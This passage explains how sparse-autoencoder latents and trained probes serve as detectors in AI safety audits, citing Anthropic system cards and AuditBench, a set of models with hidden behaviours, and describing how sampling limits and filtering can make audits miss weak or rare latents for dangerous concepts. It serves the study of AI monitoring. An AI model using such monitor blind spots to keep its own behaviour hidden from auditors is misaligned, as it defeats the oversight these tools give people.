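An operator can still use a dictionary and a probe together by taking a candidate concept from the dictionary, collecting examples of it and training a probe on them. The operator can then compare the probe with the dictionary's latent on fresh examples and keep whichever misses fewer cases at an acceptable rate of false alarms. For either detector, any bound on the miss rate comes from those fresh examples.

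### Latents in safety audits

Latents can be useful in a safety audit simply for generating leads. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features (its term for latents) among the interpretability methods the company tried as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This use does not require a known miss rate. When a latent fires, an investigator can read the transcript and judge it directly. If the latent misses a case, the investigator loses a lead but has not taken the latent's failure to fire as evidence of safety.

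According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic's SAE for Claude Mythos Preview came from a snapshot of the model taken during post-training. The investigators traced gradients to find latents that influenced the model's output. By Bal's standard, an operator would have to retest these latents on the released model before using them to monitor it.

An audit can also miss rare concepts that the SAE can detect. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, includes a tool that gives an AI auditor the latents active on 50 fixed prompts. A concept that appears in 1 per cent of such prompts has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from all 50. For each token, the tool keeps only the 50 strongest latents. A language model then discards latents it classifies as merely syntactic, along with every token whose active latents do not form a coherent group.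 These filters make the list short enough to read, but they could remove a latent for a dangerous concept if it is weak or fires among unrelated latents.
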